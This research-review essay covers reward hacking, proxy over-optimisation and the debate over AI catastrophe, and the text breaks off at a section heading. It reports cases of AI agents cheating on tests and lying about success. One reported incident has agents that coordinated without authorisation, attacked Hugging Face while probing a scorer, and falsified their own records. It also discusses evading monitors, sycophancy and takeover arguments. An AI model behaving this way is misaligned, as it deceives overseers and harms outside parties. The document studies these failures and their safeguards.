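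Developers also publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its card for GPT-5.6. But if the results improve from one card to the next, the newer model may be better aligned or it may be better at recognising tests. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it noted minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

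### How cheating can lead to other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaves in other ways. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, where cheating could earn a high reward. The model learned to cheat and, as Rogero reports, also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

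The researchers then trained the model on human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only by chatting to it would have concluded that the problem was gone.

A remedy called "inoculation prompting" worked better. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but it does so while following an instruction instead of breaking one, and the other misbehaviour is much less likely to appear. If this explanation is right, that misbehaviour comes more from learning to break instructions than from learning to cheat. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the method works, and that later research found gaps in it, such as misbehaviour that can persist but appear only in particular contexts. Making the tests harder to exploit also helps,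 because a model that never succeeds at cheating gets no reward for it.

In the experiment, training on one flawed proxy also changed the model's behaviour on tasks where that proxy was not used. This shows that optimising against a flawed proxy can produce misbehaviour that the proxy does not measure. The theorems about proxies do not cover this effect, because they treat the gap between the proxy and the true objective as fixed and describe what a search will select. The researchers had told the model how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often the effect occurs in ordinary training.

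Cheating also occurs outside tests. In a study cited by Rogero, the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2025, METR described the cheating it had observed as "relatively benign (if annoying)". The model usually explained what it was doing, and its faulty programs failed in obvious ways. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, so the attempt achieved nothing.

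In July 2026, AI agents with much the same aim attacked a real company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a string of characters as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered each other, and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

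Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the required string for any task without solving it. But they assumed that the scorer would also read their records and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate, which led to the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

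The agents' ability mattered because their goal required a long series of difficult steps. A weaker model on an impossible task would probably have failed, or tampered with the test in some obvious way. One of these agents sent hundreds of assignments to others, who passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 agents' records at random and found that nine of the agents had received assignments that led back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and together the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. They also learned to falsify their own records. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

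At most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack, so the incident would look minor if measured by frequency alone. The harm came from what those agents could do together. Their errors were not independent, because one agent's discovery immediately became available to hundreds of others. Multiplying the rate of misbehaviour by the harm one agent can do alone would not account for this.

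The incident is good evidence that greater ability can turn a familiar kind of cheating into serious harm. It is weaker evidence of how much ability contributed, because the agents were also working on hacking tasks, in large numbers, and one of the models was an internal OpenAI model known for its persistence. Training may have contributed too. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had already spent more than two months exploiting an internal system to communicate during training, without OpenAI noticing, and argues that continuing to train them reinforced the habit. A better test of the effect of ability would give weaker and stronger models the same impossible tasks, the same opportunities to communicate and the same access to the outside world.

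METR's investigation also had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records. The records were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

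AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case that month. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. Because of these conditions, the case is more useful for judging what the models can do than how often ordinary users will see such behaviour. AISI makes the same distinction in its study of cheating, where it warns that the damage could grow even if the rate stays constant.

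### Whether failures serve one goal

An AI system that persistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that makes unrelated mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of failure dominates as models reason for longer and grow larger. The research came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

They ran the same model on the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

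error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same total error, but it is right on average, so it has no bias and a variance of 9, which makes its error-incoherence 1.

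For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used an equivalent split for probabilities. They measured bias as the KL divergence between the correct answer and the model's average prediction, and variance as the average divergence between that average and each individual prediction. For programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion weights. All of these models are older than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

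The most consistent finding was that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning could be a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others but had substantially higher error-incoherence.

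When the researchers instead asked for longer reasoning by giving models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to correct mistakes. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, since it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world usually cannot average over several attempts, because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

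Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In larger models, this share was lower on easy questions and level or higher on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, error-incoherence doubles from a third to two thirds.

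Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as the models learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. They expect the failures of advanced AI systems to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

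### Objections to the Hot Mess result

The sharpest criticism is of the definition of error-incoherence. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong essay by RobertM, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1 because nearly all of its error comes from variance, but it hardly ever errs and could pursue a goal extremely well. Under the same definition, a rock would be perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing.

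RobertM also objects to the paper's emphasis. In most of the experiments on size, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Among the models that imitated a step-by-step procedure, the smaller ones missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, which is little evidence about whether a capable model would pursue a different target.

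Hägele and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that incoherence should be expected, because systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of their general type. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers do not choose systems at random, and they are working hard to build systems that can pursue a task for a long time.

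In a comment posted on their behalf, the paper's authors accepted some of this. They said that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had studied only whether a model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task, not whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. They also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

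For the kind of misbehaviour METR found, it matters that error-incoherence measures variation between attempts rather than within an attempt. Suppose a model cheats in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, and each attempt scores 1 if the model cheats and 0 if it does not, so the right answer is always 0. The squared bias is then p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is p, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total error, is 1 − p. A model that cheats in 1% of its attempts has an error-incoherence of 99%, even if it plans each of those attempts carefully and works on it for days. Rare misbehaviour is almost always incoherent by this measure, so the result cannot show that a rare attack would be clumsy or aimless.

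Another critic questioned the finding that longer reasoning goes with more varied answers. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer one can support several. Any model's answers would then vary more with longer reasoning because of the questions themselves. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out. The correlation remains, but it may be only weak evidence of how models' goals change as they think.

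Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks were largely correct, which further limits what their results show about amplification. They worry that if an objective is wrong, consistent error would dominate as models improve, because other errors would shrink while the error in the objective remained. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym come close to that case, because an agent could pass them only by cheating. Hundreds of agents with different tasks converged on the same aim.

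## Whether trained neural networks are the kind of optimiser the argument assumes

The theorems about proxies describe a system that searches widely for whatever scores highest on a fixed objective. A trained network may instead have no objective of its own, or it may pursue one only in familiar situations and consider only a few plans.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, treats optimisation as a matter of degree in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Her spectrum starts with an ordinary thermostat. Further along is a thermostat that also operates the windows, and near the far end is a system that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. No physical system reaches the end, because perfect maximisation would take too much computing. Grace thinks many useful systems could stay near the beginning. A robot controlled by a huge number of rules such as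 "if the body is in the hallway, move north" might tidy a house reliably, but it would not invent new ways to make the house tidier. She expects customers to prefer such systems if stronger maximisers keep producing unwanted side effects, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Davis (2024) presents the opposing view through a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist argues that intelligence is useful because it finds new ways to reach a goal when circumstances change, which a fixed set of behaviours cannot do. He therefore expects any very capable system to contain a general search procedure that can work towards different goals, and so to have something like a "goal slot". Grace guessed in 2022 that the systems of the time were closer to her robot. Agents that now work on software for hours, and try another approach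 when one fails, are further along her spectrum, though nobody has measured how far.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that, contrary to a common assumption, reinforcement learning usually won't produce a system that wants reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

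A trainer might press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish, since the robot was looking at rubbish and not thinking about the button. The robot may later work out what the button does, but if it cares about clearing rubbish, it would still have no reason to press it. It would see that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that it would then clear less rubbish.

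Theorems guarantee that some learning methods find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to take account of every option, however remote or dangerous. If human learning worked like that, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

He also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce reward optimisers. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people do not try to have as many as possible.

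Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without giving it an explicit model of its environment. Critics reply that these methods can still produce a network that has learned to plan for reward. Unlike the robot, language models have also read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen existing thoughts about it. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

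He also distinguishes wanting reward from finding unintended solutions, and most reported reward hacking involves the second. A model that writes the expected answers into its program may want a high reward, or it may have learned that this is how to finish such tasks. The experiment in which o3 increasingly favoured what the scoring program would reward is some evidence for the first explanation, but it does not show that o3 valued reward for its own sake.

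Even if Turner is right, over-optimisation can happen, because the training procedure searches for behaviour that scores well on the proxy, regardless of the resulting network's goals. But his argument weakens the step from "the reward is flawed" to "the model will pursue the flawed reward as far as it can".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same evolutionary example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). Turner agrees with them that a training objective does not automatically become the system's goal, but they disagree about whether developers can learn to predict what goals the system will have.

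### Extreme weights and extreme outcomes

Another objection is to the claim that an optimiser pushes to an extreme whatever its objective omits. In an online discussion of that claim, one critic pointed out that the weights of deep networks mostly stay moderate. In one standard mathematical treatment, the average change in each weight during training approaches zero as the network becomes wider.

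But small changes in the weights can have large effects. If a million weights are drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each is multiplied by either 1 or −1, and their sum is divided by 1,000, the output has a standard deviation of 1. Moving every weight by 0.001 in the direction that increases the output raises it by 1. With a trillion weights and a divisor of a million, moving each weight by 0.000001 has the same effect. The omitted variables in the argument are things in the world, such as the money in the bottle factory, and an agent can spend all of that money without any of its weights being extreme.

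The critic called the example about weights mostly irrelevant and offered a better one. Training put GPT-3 under enormous pressure to predict text accurately, but it does not behave as if it wants its predictions to be accurate. If allowed to choose its own training text, it does not pick the most predictable text available. This supports Turner's distinction between what training selects for and what the network pursues. The example is less reassuring about agents trained to bring about results in the world, such as those Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied, some of which earned a lower true reward as they became more capable.

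### Having values without trying to fool them

Turner also objects to picturing an agent as a planner that tries to get the highest possible mark from an evaluator. He imagines a mother who can choose what her son cares about. If the son cares about what she would judge to be hard work, he gains by misleading her, but he gains nothing by it if he cares about working hard. Similarly, somebody who wants a million pounds does not usually try to convince himself that he already has it.

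An agent of the second kind uses its values to decide what to think about. It may compare a few plans, notice that one seems designed to manipulate it, and stop considering that plan. The theorems instead assume a search that will find the most overrated plan wherever it is. Turner concludes that developers should not build agents that aim to satisfy an evaluator, because no evaluator they can train is likely to withstand an equally capable agent.

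An agent can still fool itself by accident, because of the optimiser's curse. When all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of error with three options and 4.9 with a million. Critics therefore say that Turner's agent is safe only because it considers so few plans, and that a more capable agent would consider more.

More capable agents may also judge plans more accurately, though. If the errors became ten times smaller while the number of options rose from three to a million, the winner would be overrated by 0.49, down from 0.85. But accurate prediction only corrects mistakes about how well a plan serves the agent's own values. If those values differ from what the designers intended, a better planner will serve the wrong values more effectively. Turner's example begins with a child who already has the right values, and giving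 an AI the right values may be the hard part.

### How large the first error is

If a model's values are close to human ones, there may be little for optimisation to amplify. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats a single pleasant moment forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. They learn from many examples and make small errors, whereas a person who writes down a list of values may forget an item altogether.

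Grace adds that people's values differ, even after long reflection. Letting an AI with values inside the human range decide the future might be no worse, on average, than letting some other person decide it. The argument therefore depends on whether training gets an AI's values close enough to human ones. She accepts that it might not, because the training data are finite and because a system with quite different goals might hide those goals, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

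Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more confident case in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, though he is much more pessimistic. One of Belrose and Pope's reasons is that AIs are "white boxes", meaning that developers can inspect and adjust every weight, which nobody can do with a human brain. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* answers that having the weights is very different from understanding them. It argues that research on what happens inside networks is slow and may produce understanding in the wrong order to help with safety.

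Some experiments suggest that training can teach the intended rule precisely. Davis's optimist cites small networks that learned addition on a clock face, where 10 plus 5 makes 3. Researchers looked inside the networks and found that some had arranged the numbers in a circle and used trigonometry to add them. The networks also correctly answered problems that were not in their training data, although countless other rules fitted that data equally well.

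She also cites image classifiers that learned to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the right digit gets 3 of every 21 labels and each wrong digit gets 2, and this small lead is enough for the classifiers to learn from. She asks why occasional mistakes by human judges should be disastrous if networks tolerate this much noise.

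One answer is that mistakes cancel out only if they are random. If the people labelling the digits regularly read a 7 as a 1, more data will teach the network to do the same. The pessimist in the dialogue expects people to make shared mistakes when they judge answers, and to reward whatever looks good to them. Training would then favour a model that understands its judges over one that has their values. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* similarly argues that people choose between a system's outputs, so a system can produce the outputs they prefer without being the kind of system they would prefer.

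The pessimist also distinguishes knowing about a trait from having it. A model can predict what a kind person would say without being kind, just as someone can predict what a drunk person would say without being drunk. The optimist replies that if a model reliably behaves kindly, its internal workings do not matter. This is a good reply for situations like those in training, but to predict whether the model will also behave kindly in new ones, people need to know why it behaves that way.

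The comparison with faces is also weak because an image generator usually produces a typical face, not the image that another network would rate as most face-like. A search for the highest rating can find a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. Researchers can train image classifiers to resist such patterns, and *The Standard Analogy* (2024), Davis's sequel, notes that images built to fool these improved classifiers also affect how people see them. This is progress towards human-like perception, but it does not prove that no damaging pattern remains.

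In the sequel, the pessimist supposes that a good future requires specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, or picking out about one possibility in 10³⁰. If every training example ruled out half the remaining goals, 100 examples would be enough. But even a billion examples can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour on all of them. The difficulty therefore depends less on the number of bits than on whether the training data distinguish the intended goals from the alternatives.

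Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent a catastrophe, but they do not discuss in detail how difficult the alignment problems are, so Grace's question about how close is close enough remains open.

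### Optimisation around the network

Davis's optimist thinks reinforcement learning is fairly safe if most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. Such a model solves problems largely by copying the steps a person would take, and a little reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only steers it. She agrees that it would be dangerous if the core abilities came directly from searching for reward. Her argument is therefore weaker when developers use more reinforcement learning, and since 2024 they have used more of it to train models that reason at length and act as agents.

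Search at run time adds more optimisation. If a coding agent writes 1,000 programs and submits the one with the highest test score, that is about 10 bits of selection, even if no weights change and the model has no goal. User preferences also add optimisation, because developers train on user feedback and keep the versions users prefer. Choosing the most popular of eight versions adds three bits. This kind of selection would be expected to favour flattery, and one of the failures Yudkowsky and Soares cite is an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic.

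Together, these forms of selection can act as a strong optimiser even if the network itself is a weak one. The evidence that models' errors vary from one attempt to the next does not rule this out, because selection can repeatedly keep the attempts that share a fault and so produce a consistent result.

### Whether the argument can be tested

Barnett and colleagues raise a different objection, that the case for catastrophe makes no predictions anyone could check in time. They ask for a theory that predicts something about present systems and could turn out to be wrong, but they do not demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. They have an interest in the question, since they are founders of the AI company Mechanize and begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

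Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of evidence that AIs have "alien drives", including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of friendly motives, since many different goals could make an AI act friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would suggest that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

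The biscuit example shows that a suspicion needs more support than consistency with the facts. But people trust colleagues because of long experience with human beings, and they have no comparable experience with systems more capable than their makers. Davis's pessimist instead compares the AI to a con man who borrows $5 and returns it. Lending him a larger sum is still not safe, because he may have returned the money to win trust. If two hypotheses predict an observation equally well, the observation should not change anyone's mind about which is true. So good behaviour is useful evidence about an AI too weak to deceive anyone, but much weaker evidence about one that could deceive people and knows they are watching.

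Barnett and colleagues also criticise the comparison with evolution. They point out that natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network that produces the behaviour. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, because someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. *The Standard Analogy* adds a comparison with selective breeding, which has produced loyal dogs but also aggressive hens, when breeders selected the birds that laid the most eggs in a shared coop. Breeders could have foreseen the aggression by thinking about how one hen can lay more eggs than its neighbours. The optimist takes this as a sign that careful designers can predict such failures, but the pessimist asks whether they will do so in advance every time.

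He says he can predict the endpoint better than the path to it, and that he is not claiming GPT-4 is deceptive. One reader of the Mechanize essay similarly argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can still be a good reason to worry. This is true, but it limits how confident the pessimists can be, because if nothing observed so far could count against their theory, those observations cannot make it nearly certain.

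Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over, which would give developers time to find and fix problems. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. This is also a prediction, and it depends on developers being able to see failures and on repairs still working as systems improve.

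The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after their essay, provides some evidence for both sides. They had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks, and the attack grew out of reward hacking, with no sign that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. However, the agents coordinated without authorisation and falsified records, so the failure was neither minor nor immediately obvious to the people responsible.

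Grace makes her objections easier to test by describing what the world would look like if each were right. If small differences in values are harmless, for instance, a person who heard only a system's intentions could not guess whether it was an AI or a human. If the pressure towards goal-directedness is weak, companies will have no trouble building AIs that are not agents, and training will never produce an agent unexpectedly.

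### A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

A coding agent is an example of where the two sides differ. Its developers ask it to repair faulty programs and reward it when a program passes its tests. On hard tasks, an honest attempt at a repair passes 60% of the time. Writing the expected answers directly into the program always passes but doesn't fix the fault.

On Turner's view, what matters is what the agent already tends to do, because training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. Let p be the share of attempts in which it writes in the answers. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each update raises the log-odds of this cheat, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], by an amount proportional to

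p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.6)

The last factor is the cheat's advantage over honest work. On easy tasks, where honest repairs always pass, this advantage is zero and training does not favour cheating. When p is tiny, the change is also tiny. An agent that starts by cheating once in 10,000 attempts needs about 90 times as many updates to reach the point of cheating half the time as an agent that starts at once in 100. Developers who keep the cheat rare, or notice it early, may therefore prevent it from becoming established.

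The pessimist would reply that as long as some tasks are too hard to do honestly, cheating has an advantage, and more training makes it more common. A language model has also read about ways to fool tests, so p may not start very small. Searching at run time makes the agent more likely to submit a cheat, even without further training. If the agent cheats once in 10,000 attempts but makes 1,000 attempts at a task it cannot do honestly, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of them is a cheat. That attempt passes the tests, so the agent submits it.

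Suppose the agent has learned to cheat, and the developers add hidden tests that programs with written-in answers will fail. If the agent had learned only a habit, further training should replace it fairly easily. Davis's optimist cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to teach it to go to the coin. If the coding agent has instead learned to get programs past the tests by any available means, it will look for another way, such as finding the file that contains the hidden tests.

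Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving a series of increasingly capable agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating in a way that training has never rewarded. Every familiar cheat would fail. If the agents report failure, and correcting one kind of cheating also prevents others even as the agents become more capable, the optimists are probably right about how networks learn. If more capable agents find new cheats more often, and correcting one only leads them to another, the pessimists are probably right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved more as the pessimists would expect, but their earlier training may already have rewarded some of what they did. Honest results would also be weak evidence if the agents could tell they were being tested, so the tasks have to look like ordinary work.

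## Ways to limit how hard a system optimises

If the danger comes from optimising a flawed proxy too hard, developers can optimise it less. Goldilocks' Law, from Marklund and colleagues, supports this in principle, since an agent with some very crude proxies can do better than no agent at all if it optimises them weakly enough. The practical problem is finding a limit that blocks harmful options without blocking most useful ones.

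### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed replacing the maximiser with a "quantiliser". A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by their expected proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

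A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by its harm, so it can't be more than 1/q times as high either, even when it includes harms nobody has thought of. If the trusted distribution does £5 of harm per decision on average, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does at most £500 on average. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that guarantees the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected proxy score.

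The ceiling is only as good as the trusted distribution:

| Chance of disaster under the trusted distribution | Highest possible chance with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | Certain |

In the last row, the guarantee gives no protection. Suppose 1% of the trades a person might make would earn a fortune by crashing the stock market. If those trades have the highest expected profit, they make up the entire top 1%, so a quantiliser choosing from the top 1% crashes the market every time.

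Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. If an agent makes 20 decisions and picks from the top half each time, it can make a particular sequence about a million times (2²⁰) as likely as it would otherwise be. If the agent instead chooses once from the top half of all complete plans, no plan becomes more than twice as likely, but the agent then selects only very weakly for better plans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of £1,000 and half have a hidden cost of £1,000. These effects average to zero across the distribution, but if the actions with hidden costs score higher on the proxy, the quantiliser will select those and discard the others. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction,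 only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tested the method on three games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a simulated robot had to travel forwards, but its proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. The agent that maximised this proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations beat the maximiser in all three games, although the theory guaranteed nothing in two of them. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better in the robot game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two.

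Choosing at random among good options also helps when some of the rewards are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that spreads its choices over all states whose observed reward is at least δ. If a share c of those states are actually worth nothing, the average true reward is still at least δ × (1 − c), which is 0.855 when δ = 0.9 and c = 5%. A maximiser might instead go straight to a state with a false reward and stay there.

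A quantiliser might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will avoid this if such delegation would be very unusual under the trusted distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its limit on optimisation when it improves itself or builds other agents. And for an AI that imitates AI engineers, writing a powerful optimiser would not be unusual.

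### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. They train the model to maximise

expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If β is 0.1, an answer that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of about 22,000. Unlike a quantiliser, this method puts no fixed ceiling on how much more likely an answer can become, which is why Kwa and colleagues found that it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

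The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that distance from the original model is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. If overseers can't recognise reward hacking, they can't tell whether the penalty is strong enough to prevent it.

Early stopping has the same difficulty. Aouad and colleagues' rule sets a KL budget from the amount of preference data, but it depends on a simplified model of answers. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. However, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter. If it rises and then falls, a developer can search for the single peak by measuring the reward.

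These two positions are compatible. Finding the peak by measurement requires some way to measure the true reward, and usually means optimising slightly past the peak. That is acceptable when the result is a worse summary of a Reddit post. Measurement is a bad method if going past the peak causes irreversible harm, or if the true reward falls as suddenly as it did for some of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's agents.

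### Staying close to an imitation

A KL penalty keeps a system close to a base model, which is only an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the penalty unreliable for advanced systems. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to assign some probability to actions that people would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then find those actions and make them more likely.

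Their main theorem uses an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might describe human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises reward. No amount of past data can distinguish the two, so the second program gets less weight only because it is longer.

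Suppose the extra length is 20 bits. The imitator then gives the second kind of program about a millionth of the weight of the first. A system that waits for the event and then switches to maximising reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, however long it continues. A KL budget of 20 bits would therefore let the system switch with probability 1. A quantiliser with q = 0.01, applied to the system's whole course of action, could raise the chance of the switch from one in a million to at most one in 10,000.

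More human data helps very little. As the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complicated, so the switch incurs a larger penalty. But Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. Another network scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student scored 0.5 out of 1, and the agents learned to exploit this by saying nothing, which often led the student to say nothing too. The agents used much of their KL budget to start this pattern, and continuing it used little.

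GPT-3.5 compared the resulting conversations with the base model's and preferred the base model's teacher 84.7% of the time with the smaller budget and 88.7% with the larger one. A budget of 10 nats allows a behaviour with a base probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers repeatedly responds to students with silence. In longer conversations, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter ones with the smaller budget and more frequent with the larger one, so the researchers advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

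A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and the reward was a poor measure of good teaching. Cohen and colleagues also accept that current models are too weak to test the theorem directly. But the experiment supports an important step in the argument, that a small budget can allow a simple, lasting change in behaviour that people would rarely show.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers all the reasonably plausible hypotheses about what a person would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2%, the imitator gives it 0%. Where the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that it asks for help. As long as the correct hypothesis is among those considered, a system within a given KL budget of this imitator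 is also within that budget of the real person. But nobody knows how to build a practical version.

### Pessimistic and ensemble reward models

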